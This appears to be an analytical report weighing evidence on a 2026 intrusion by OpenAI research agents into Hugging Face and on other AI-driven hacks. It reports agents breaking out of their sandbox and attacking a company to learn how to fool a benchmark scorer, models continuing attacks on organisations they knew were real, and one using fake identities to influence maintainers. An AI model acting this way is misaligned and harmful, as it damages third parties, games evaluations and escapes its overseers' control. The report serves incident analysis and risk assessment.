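METR found that within hours of setting up the message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and one of them had confirmed that the method worked. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days later. The agents expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the answers they already had would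 have passed.

METR has the better evidence on why the agents took the files. Agents that can already produce every answer have little reason to steal them, and the agents' written reasoning most often mentioned curiosity about the scorer. The files themselves don't show the motive, because an agent could use solved examples either to copy the answers or to study how the scorer had judged them. Cotra says that some agents may have wanted the answers, and that many joined simply because an attack was under way. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because AISI has found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

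OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for material, including solutions, that would help with their tasks. JFrog, Scientific American and Platformer all repeated the original explanation in July, but they were writing about OpenAI's announcement and had no separate evidence of what the agents were looking for. Their coverage made the explanation look better supported than it was.

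Changes like these don't necessarily make a source unreliable. Dubach argues that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and what changed, whereas a silent one hides it. OpenAI put dated updates above its original statement, which is good practice, but it didn't use them to withdraw the sentence about what "all evidence suggests".

### A checklist for judging an incident report

Before relying on an incident report, a reader should ask:

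- Which records did the authors have? A victim can usually show what happened to its systems, but may not know which model was responsible or how many agents took part.
- What did each party establish before they spoke to each other?
- Which claims help the author's reputation or sales? Those need outside support most.
- What does each number count? "Thirty targets" doesn't mean thirty victims, and "90% of the work" means little without a definition of work.
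- Can an outsider check anything, such as a software repair, a named victim or an indicator of compromise?
- Do the other sources have their own evidence, or are they repeating the first one?
- If there was an outside inquiry, who chose its scope, and who could cut its report?
- Have the authors dated their corrections and left the original text in place?

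## What does a single intrusion leave unknown about a model's abilities?

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a large group of AI agents can break into a real company. But a single success gives defenders little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed if repeated, or how much further the agents could have gone.

### The missing denominator

To turn a success into a success rate, someone has to know the denominator, meaning the number of attempts that produced it. Suppose a model breaks into a network once in ten independent attempts. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 10%, but a much weaker model could have been lucky and a much stronger one unlucky. A 95% interval covers the rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower end, L, is the rate at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

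1 − (1 − L)¹⁰ = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.3%.

Its upper end, U, is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − U)¹⁰ + 10U(1 − U)⁹ = 0.025, so U ≈ 45%.

The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

| Result | Simple estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 success in 10 attempts | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 1 success in 1,000 attempts | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
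| 7 successes in 10 attempts | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 12 successes in 12 attempts | 100% | 74% to 100% |

An incident report that describes one break-in and mentions no failures could reflect one success in ten attempts or one in 1,000. The attacker's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to nearly a half. A record of seven successes in ten attempts is still a small sample, but it makes a true rate below about 35% unlikely.

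GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than GPT-6 Astra, completed AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, which gives a far more precise estimate of its success rate there than a single intrusion could. But small tests can also mislead. Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview finished an easier range in 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 runs. The intervals for their success rates, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap so much that the newer version may be no better on that range.

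### Why the sums fail for Hugging Face

These calculations only work if it is clear what counts as an attempt, and in July it wasn't. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR could not publish a more exact figure because OpenAI withheld some quantities as intellectual property. Suppose the number was 20,000. If each agent made one attempt and the break-in was the only success, the success rate was 0.005%. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack counts as a success, the rate was 3.5%. If the whole group counts as one attempt, the rate was 100%, with an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

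The agents' results also depended on each other. On 11 July, one agent shared its method for reading files from Hugging Face's servers, and the proportion of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Because a single discovery changed what hundreds of agents did, treating them as hundreds of separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows by how much. If n results have an average correlation of r with each other, they are worth about

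n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With 700 agents and a correlation of 0.1, which is an invented figure, that comes to about 10. So even a weak link between the agents would leave a defender with roughly as much information as ten separate attempts, and the links in July were probably strong.

METR thinks that by cooperating, the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. Some of the agents' experiments required one of them to risk wrecking its own task so that others could learn from the result. A lone agent can't do this because it has nobody to pass the result to. But METR ran no experiments to check how hard the milestones were, and most of the ones it lists concern the agents' efforts to fool the benchmark's scoring, not the break-in.

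Failures are much harder to find in the published accounts than successes. The introduction to OpenAI's technical report mentions "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities" but gives no count. METR describes some of the agents' larger failures. For example, the agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, but METR never saw them get the test system to use one. They also looked for ways to erase earlier entries from their own records, apparently without success. By 13 July, they had broken into a technology company to look for a general method of fooling the scorer, but they still had not found one.

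### Conditions that may not recur

OpenAI calls the intrusion "an outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But in the same report, OpenAI tells companies to treat attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat, and expects those attacks to be more sophisticated than this one.

Both statements can be true, because the unusual circumstances mostly explain why the agents attacked, and so are evidence about propensity. A criminal who instructs agents to attack a company gives them a reason to do so, so the same circumstances would not need to recur.

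The impossible tasks are the clearest example. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. According to METR, the benchmark's creators think a higher share of the tasks, 30 to 40%, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Both figures may be right, because METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer, so some of the 700 "solved" tasks may have been solved in a way that wasn't intended.

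An agent with a solvable task would have had less reason to look for help. But people often give agents impossible tasks by accident, as with OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May.

OpenAI also gave some of the agents far more reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem) than customers can buy in its products, because it wanted to find the limits of its models' abilities. Agents with more tokens were more likely to join the message board, and some agents ran for days. An attacker with an ordinary account could not give a model that many tokens, although a well-funded group running its own model might.

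Training had also made this behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Another developer's model, trained differently, might be just as skilled but give up much sooner.

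The target's exposure also affected how hard the attack was. The agents got in through the part of Hugging Face's system that processes files from strangers. Willison (2026) quotes the blogger Martin Alderson, who says the company has an "enormous attack surface", with more interfaces that run untrusted models and code than he could count, though he adds that it has definitely invested in defences. A law firm that accepts only documents from its clients gives an attacker fewer places to start. The July intrusion is therefore weaker evidence about such a firm than about the many companies that convert, preview or run what their users send them.

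### How much did OpenAI's production setup reduce the behaviour?

The agents in the July incident ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the production software and instructions in place, but calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI's report attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

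This is a finding about propensity. Telling a model to stay within bounds doesn't remove its knowledge of how to break into computers. If somebody replaces those instructions with an order to attack, the model still has the same skills, and only its refusal training and the filters could stop it from using them.

Even a hundredfold reduction in attempts to break out may not be enough when a developer runs many agents. Suppose a model tries to break out in half of its runs, and better instructions cut this to 0.5%. That would still leave about 100 attempts in 20,000 runs. In July, a single agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers and told the rest.

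OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards as a whole would have prevented the incident. It ran its automatic reviewer over records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. METR, which was not asked to assess this, likewise thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. But this test doesn't show what the agents would have done next if the reviewer had stopped them. They might have tried to get around it, since they spent days trying to deceive a scorer that they only imagined was reading their work.

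A later comparison shows that a model's propensity to attempt break-ins can be a misleading measure of its capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that uses ExploitGym's hardest tasks and offers the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, a later and more capable model, never did.

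How much we can infer from zero attempts also depends on the number of tests. If OpenAI ran 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. A model's behaviour in one situation also may not carry over to another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. This is a much smaller improvement than a fall from 56% to zero. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so its misbehaviour may be harder to spot.

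### What each model contributed

The research model did most of the attack, though news reports often described it as the work of "OpenAI's models". The model is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. According to OpenAI, an agent running this model was responsible for the main confirmed chain of break-ins at Hugging Face, and other agents running it reached the company's code, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

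Sol's confirmed part was much smaller. One Sol agent checked that some exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and created a repository. Another repeated an attack that other agents had already developed, ran code on a production machine, and got temporary credentials for that machine, but its attempts to reach further failed. Two more read small amounts of protected data. One of these read ten rows, using a credential it had taken from the message board.

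The July intrusion is therefore good evidence that Sol can carry out an attack somebody else has worked out, at least with its filters off, but poor evidence that it could have worked out the Hugging Face attack on its own. Irregular's tests, in which Sol found new flaws in widely used software, are better evidence of that ability.

Sol ran only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but that doesn't prove it was less capable than the research model. It accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts, or 10%, that METR received from a search for agents that had used the main message board. This suggests that Sol agents on the board were roughly half as likely to join the attack as other agents there. They could have been less skilled, less persistent or more reluctant, or many could have finished before the attack began. We can't separate these explanations without knowing how many agents of each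 kind OpenAI launched and how long they ran.

How OpenAI trained the research model affects whether the incident shows that current methods of training models to behave don't work. Many people took it as proof that they don't. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris called this argument invalid, because he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no such training. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, pointed out that this was a guess. METR later reported that the research model was not a "helpful-only" version, which would have lacked that training. But OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's report, so outsiders still can't tell how much safety training the model had received before the July incident.

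The public cannot use the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated, and the version of Sol that customers could use had filters and stricter refusals. Newer models are better evidence of what publicly available models can do now. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, seven weeks after the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra is more capable and more efficient than Sol and was not involved in the attack.

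The public can use only part of Astra's skill. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other filters supplement those refusals. How dangerous a released model is depends heavily on whether these safeguards work, and the July intrusion couldn't test them because OpenAI had switched most of them off.

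### Did the intrusion meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, has two high risk levels for hacking, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt the model's development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In July, Platformer reported that AI safety experts said the intrusion showed OpenAI's models had reached Critical. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked about this.

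The experts based their case on a sentence in the framework about a model that can build working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Each part of that description needs its own evidence.

| Wording | What the intrusion showed |
| --- | --- |
| Working attacks on unknown flaws | The agents found and used such flaws in Artifactory, the package service, and at Hugging Face |
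| "Of all severity levels" | One intrusion can show only some of the range |
| "Many" systems | The agents broke into the systems of two companies, with more limited access elsewhere |
| "Hardened" | OpenAI's own report says the agents attacked "hardened production environments" |
| "Critical" | Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI developers, but it isn't a hospital or a power grid |
| "Without human intervention" | Nobody directed the agents at Hugging Face |

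The word "many" is the biggest obstacle to meeting the condition. Two companies are not many, and a model that got into those two might fail against the next fifty. But "many" could refer either to different products or to the number of computers that run them. Artifactory is a commercial product that other companies also run, so an attack on one unknown flaw in it might work in many places. If "many" refers to computers, the intrusion comes closer to meeting the condition, although the agents attacked only OpenAI's copy.

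Platformer quoted only one of two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical. The other, given in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. This condition doesn't require the targets to be critical systems, or require many of them. In July, the agents chose a target, planned the attack and completed it without being given even the general goal of breaking into a company. The experts would have had a stronger case if they had relied on this condition.

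Two doubts remain. The first, which seems fairly weak, is that the framework describes what "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents did this together. Almost all of them ran the same model, and an attacker could also run hundreds of copies. The second is whether the strategy was novel. OpenAI describes some of the agents' methods as creative, but also says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". A security expert might well say the agents carried out a familiar plan unusually fast.

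On 7 August, OpenAI said that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, at the High level, which is below Critical. That is reasonable for Sol, given its small part in the attack, but the statement doesn't name the research model. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", meaning Critical, which implies that it had never given the research model that rating. Fortune, however, describes Astra as the first model OpenAI plans to release that meets the threshold, so an unreleased model could already have met it.

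OpenAI based Astra's rating on tests, not on the intrusion. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the rating and the intrusion as separate developments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's known browser flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on the new set, and found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, it also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

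Those results also cover only a few products. OpenAI doesn't say whether "many" refers to products or computers. If it refers to products, OpenAI's published evidence for Astra is more limited than the wording seems to require. If it refers to computers, a flaw in a popular browser easily qualifies, but a flaw in Artifactory might too.

It did apply a more cautious standard on 7 August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. By that standard, the research model should have counted as well. The intrusion made the second condition very hard to rule out, though it didn't prove that the model met the first.

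What happened to the research model didn't depend on the rating. OpenAI had shut down its workloads by 23 July and stopped all its training two days later. The rating would have mattered more for what the public knew. If OpenAI had announced in July that a model had reached Critical, other companies would have known about six weeks earlier to expect this level of skill from the next release.

### How much further could the agents have gone?

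An intrusion shows the minimum the attackers could do under the conditions they faced. They may have been able to do more, because an attacker can stop for reasons unrelated to ability.

The agents in July seem to have stopped for several such reasons. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the coordinators and other agents whose runs ended together early on 12 July, and doesn't know whether they would otherwise have reached their goals. Another leading agent sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to attack. They found no connection, and it then appeared to stop pursuing those systems.

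Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their weights, the numbers that make up a model, out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The intrusion doesn't show whether they could have, because copying themselves would not have helped with the benchmark and they may never have tried.

METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm in other circumstances, and nobody can rerun the deactivated research model to find out.

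### Cowen and Alexander on the mild harm

For a break-in of this size, the damage was small. The attackers read very little customer data, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. In Alexander's account, the economist Tyler Cowen found this reassuring. The argument is that people had warned about AI systems attacking companies, and when one did, the result wasn't so bad, so we should worry less about the next one.

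Alexander answered by comparing the incident to the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. He also imagined a patient diagnosed with cancer who takes comfort because the first symptom is a mild cough, and an observer at Pearl Harbor who relaxes because the first bomb hits an empty part of a ship. Cancer and hurricanes get worse after a mild start. At Pearl Harbor, more bombs follow, and although they are no stronger than the first, some will hit people. Alexander thinks both patterns apply to AI, because models keep improving and will have many more chances to do harm.

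He mainly argues that the mild outcome adds little to what we already know. Before July, people could still just about doubt that an AI system would attack a company unprompted. Now that this doubt is gone, we can estimate the danger from everything people already know about hacking, including that many attacks have been very damaging.

One mild intrusion supports Cowen's inference, but only slightly. Suppose we think it equally likely that half of all such intrusions do serious damage or that only 5% do. A mild outcome has a 50% chance in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. Seeing one should therefore raise our confidence in the 5% rate from 50% to about 66%, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that half of future intrusions will be serious. Without prior assumptions, a single mild case is compatible with any rate of serious harm from 0% to 97.5%.

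Alexander's comparisons also have a weakness. We know hurricanes are worse near the centre because people have recorded many of them. There is no such record for attacks that AI systems start on their own, so a first case should count for more as evidence than a first cloud does. Records of human hackers may be a poor guide, because most human hackers want money, secrets or disruption, whereas these agents were mostly looking for information about a scoring program.

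That difference in aims also means that the lack of damage is almost no evidence of how much damage the agents could have done. They had wide access to a company's systems but little reason to destroy anything, while someone using the same access for extortion would have had a strong reason to. The mild harm is some evidence of how these agents tend to behave, and Cowen has a case on that narrower point.

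The victim's response also affected the outcome, and a less watchful company might have suffered more from the same agents. The Marginal Revolution post *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the intrusion "a very serious breach". It describes as somewhat reassuring that people detected, contained and disclosed the attack, but notes that Hugging Face bore the consequences of OpenAI's experiment.

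Another way to judge the danger is to look at many companies instead of one. Marginal Revolution (2026) discusses a study by Rustam Jamilov, Hélène Rey and Ahmed Tahoun that used the earnings calls of more than 14,000 firms to measure exposure to cyber risk. They found that this exposure affects share prices and predicts real attacks, and they put its global cost at roughly $1 trillion a year. The blog also discusses whether the market falls of July 2026 reflected higher cyber risk, and suggests that the best-defended companies may have lost most, the opposite of what one would expect.

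This approach avoids generalising from a single case, but share prices reflect the losses investors expect after allowing for defences, safeguards and how many people want to attack. Stable prices could mean that investors think models are weak, or that they think defenders will cope with strong ones. Investors could also be wrong about a danger that is only a few months old.

### Why few incidents do not mean little capability

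Before July, no AI system was known to have broken into a company by itself, but Epoch AI explains why this was weak evidence that none could. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted who could use their most capable models for hacking, and models that anyone could download were not yet as good. People with access to the restricted models mostly used them for defence. Epoch AI therefore expects that the main effect so far has been to improve security, and points to a large increase in the number of serious software flaws that people have reported and fixed.

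For an incident to become public, somebody also has to notice it, recognise that an AI system was responsible, and say so. Suppose that models can break into companies. In a given year, there might be a 10% chance that one does, a 50% chance that the victim works out what happened, and a 50% chance that the victim then tells the public. The chance of a public report is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, so the chance of a year without one is 97.5% if models are capable, compared with 100% if they aren't. Someone who was 50% confident that models can't break into companies should be about 51% confident after a year without a report.

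The numbers are invented, but detection does have delays and gaps. OpenAI agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, and the public didn't learn of it until after the July attack. Anthropic's record had looked clean until it reviewed more than 141,000 old test runs and found three incidents.

A lack of public reports becomes stronger evidence that models lack an ability as access spreads and detection improves. If each of the three chances in the example were 90%, a capable model would produce a public report in about 73% of years. One year without a report would then raise an observer's confidence that models lack the ability from 50% to 79%. Epoch AI expects many more attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if models as capable as those in July become widely available. People can check this prediction in the same way.

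## What does the record of other AI intrusions add?

Since late 2025, companies and investigators have reported several other break-ins in which an AI model did much of the work. The main ones are a series of thefts from Mexican government agencies, a ransomware attack, and tests at Anthropic and Meta in which models reached real organisations. These cases involve different models, attackers and targets, so they give some idea of how typical the Hugging Face intrusion was.

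### The breaches in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to the Israeli startup Gambit Security. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit's researchers were trying new ways to observe hackers online when they came across publicly available evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations with Claude about the Mexican breach.

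Conversations like these are better evidence of a model's role than traces on a victim's machines, because they record what the attacker asked for and how the model answered. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Digital Spirits puts the automated share of the attack at about 75%. This figure, like Anthropic's for GTG-1002, is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as work.

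Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which strongly suggests that it found evidence of misuse. OpenAI also confirmed that the user had tried to break its rules, but said that its tools had refused to comply, according to Dataconomy. Later analysis found that GPT models had processed the data the attacker collected and written it up in Spanish. Both accounts could be true, since a model that refuses to help with an attack may still summarise files if the user doesn't mention where they came from.

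The size of the theft is less certain. SC Media reports Gambit's figure of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists and civil registry files. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure can't be a count of individual taxpayers. The tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach altogether. They had an obvious reason to deny it, but Gambit also had a reason to play up its findings, which it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classes the case as a real incident despite the denials. But that entry, which an AI system wrote, relies on the report and on expert comment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

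One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that part of the attack. Dragos' report, *AI in the Breach*, is based on more than 350 files, most of them attack programs that AI had written. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server linked to the systems that control the water equipment, recognised its importance without being told, and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

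The attacker had not set out to find control systems and showed no real knowledge of them. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can point its user to a target the user would have missed, but not that the model could have interfered with the water supply. Dragos, which sells protection for industrial systems, concludes that current models bring no new abilities specific to those systems. This conclusion deserves some weight because the company has little reason to play down the threat.

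### The JADEPUFFER ransomware

Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER the first ransomware attack run by a language model, based on how the attacker's code behaved. Michael Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with plain-language notes explaining the purpose of each step. Language models often annotate throwaway code, which people rarely do. When one login failed, the attacker corrected the specific cause within 31 seconds. The attacker also read text on the first machine and acted on its meaning. Sysdig describes that text as planted, so the machine was probably a decoy.

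This is strong evidence that a model wrote the code and chose many of the steps. A conventional program can retry a login quickly, but it usually can't diagnose an unexpected error. We can infer much less about the person behind the attack. In his report, Clark calls the operation "driven end-to-end" by a model, but he later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The model ran the rest, though Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions.

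The attack succeeded as sabotage but was badly designed for extortion. The model encrypted 1,342 configuration items on the victim's database server and deleted the originals, then left a ransom note. But it never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address in the note also appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, and Sysdig can't tell whether the operator controlled it or the model reproduced it from its training data. The model wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

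The campaign continued despite these mistakes. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported a follow-up on 20 July with ransomware built to destroy AI model files.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In the Anthropic and Meta cases, nobody intended the models to target the victims. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models and varied considerably in seriousness. In four test runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

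Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

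Anthropic holds the transcripts, so its account is strong evidence of what the models did. The account also allows a rough rate to be calculated, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But that total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic didn't publish how many had a live connection. The rate among runs with a live connection could be much higher.

AISI's 122 test runs produced a similar problem, although AISI had provided the internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action against a real target, while Anthropic counted break-ins. In the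 most serious case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to influence an open-source project's maintainers. ComplexDiscovery reports that the attempts failed and that AISI found no resulting harm.

Meta has published far less. It confirmed that a mistake by Irregular, which was running the test, gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal systems. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...* that Meta told Fortune it would publish a full retrospective. On 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for basic facts such as a timeline, the model's instructions and whether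 its task was solvable.

Her letter also shows how an account can go beyond the evidence as people repeat it. The letter treats Muse Spark 1.1 as the model Meta had named, but the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed this. It also refers to models' "successful efforts" to get onto the internet from sealed environments. OpenAI's models did this, but in the Anthropic and Meta cases the connection was already open. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case was neither a sandbox escape nor sophisticated.

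| Case | Who acted | What the AI did | Outcome | Reported by | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown attacker with Claude and GPT models | About 75% of the work, by one estimate | Large theft of records from nine agencies, some of which deny it | Gambit | Strong on the AI's role, weaker on the size of the theft |
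| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | The same attacker | Most of the technical work | Entry to the office network but not the control systems | Dragos, using Gambit's material | Strong |
| JADEPUFFER, disclosed in July 2026 | Unknown operator and model | Most steps after a person chose the victim | Permanent loss of data | Sysdig | Strong on automation, weak on the person's role |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Three Claude models | Everything after the test began | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | Strong, though Anthropic holds most of the records |
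| Meta's test, disclosed in August 2026 | A Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Apparently everything after the test began | Break-in at one organisation | Meta and Irregular | Strong that it happened, weak on the details |

Some of the five rows share a source or a cause, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so a serious problem with that material would affect both Mexican cases. Irregular described the Meta incident as the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Those two rows are closer to one event than two when estimating how often test environments fail. They are more independent as evidence about models, because two developers' models both attacked real targets when the same fault made it possible.

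### Collections of incidents

METR's list of 44 incidents comes from its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information. The Decoder mentions agents that gave themselves extra access or tried to hide what they had done, so the list is better evidence of how agents misbehave than of how well they can hack.

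The record shows that agents from more than one developer misbehaved. But the 44 incidents can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents did. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, which would make later counts easier to interpret.

In September, Anthropic published a different kind of collection, *Countering misuse of AI*, about people who misuse its models. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it, indexes the report under 37 labels in the style of Anthropic's GTG-1002. This suggests Anthropic was tracking far more groups than the few that made the news. But the report covers misuse generally, so some of the groups may not have been hacking at all, and those that were may not all have succeeded.

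Anthropic also widened the search of its own records after a first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that all four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Finding so few cases in thousands of times as many transcripts is some reassurance that the company had not missed a large number, provided the search could recognise them.

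### Attack figures from autumn 2026

National agencies have the best evidence on whether attacks are becoming more common, since they receive reports from many victims and individual cases can't show a trend.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were quicker, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency had not seen new kinds of attack. It thought ordinary good security would stop almost all of them.

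Figures from Japan are more dramatic but harder to attribute to AI. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose more than sevenfold. People suspect AI in many of the cases, but a single flaw in a widely used product could produce a burst of reports whether or not the attackers used AI.

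Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), which covers the FBI's warning of 5 December, reports that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The Monterrey case shows that attackers can target a system without breaking into it.

Epoch AI had predicted many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if equally capable models became widely available. The autumn figures support only part of that prediction so far. Attacks seem to have become much more frequent, but the British agency did not find them more sophisticated. This fits test results showing that open models still lagged behind the best closed ones.

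### What the cases have in common

Most of the attackers relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Dragos found that many of the techniques used in Mexico were well documented in public sources. JADEPUFFER exploited flaws that were up to five years old, and Anthropic's models got in with basic methods. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents found new flaws, is an exception. ITPro mentions a possible second exception, which Google's researchers think is the first AI-built attack on an unknown flaw.

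The models mainly reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed. Dragos estimates that Claude cut the work of building attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Claude wrote one program of 17,000 lines, with 49 modules based on publicly known techniques. The Hugging Face case could not provide evidence of this speedup because it had no human attacker for the models to help.

There is also good evidence that AI-assisted hacking has spread beyond state groups. The GTG-1002 attacks of September 2025 were linked to a government and needed people to build elaborate software around the model. By the following July, someone was running destructive attacks with an agent that failed to save its encryption key. By November, the British agency was describing attackers who used cheap models and resold accounts.

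The evidence on how skilled these people are is weaker. Dataconomy saw signs of considerable technical skill in the Mexican attack, and Gambit thought a foreign government might be involved. But Clark points out that good technique, which used to imply a capable person, may now show only that the attacker had a capable model.

The market for these tools had also not developed far by the summer. ZeroFox had seen a boom in stolen AI accounts and chatbots adapted for crime during the first half of 2026, but no ready-made kits for agent-run attacks. It considered agent-written code unreliable and likely to produce broken extortion demands. An attacker in July still had to assemble an agent, even if the agent could then do most of the hacking.

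### Why the public record is biased

Investigators are more likely to find careless attackers. Gambit could read the Mexican attacker's conversations because they were publicly available, and Sysdig probably caught JADEPUFFER with a decoy. An attacker who protects their records and avoids obvious targets is less likely to appear in either company's reports.

This could make attacks look more dependent on known flaws than they are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 intrusions involving AI use known flaws and 100 use new ones. If investigators detect 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find 90 and 2. Known flaws would account for about 98% of the cases they find but only 90% of all the intrusions. The numbers are invented, but defenders do have more ways to look for flaws they know about.

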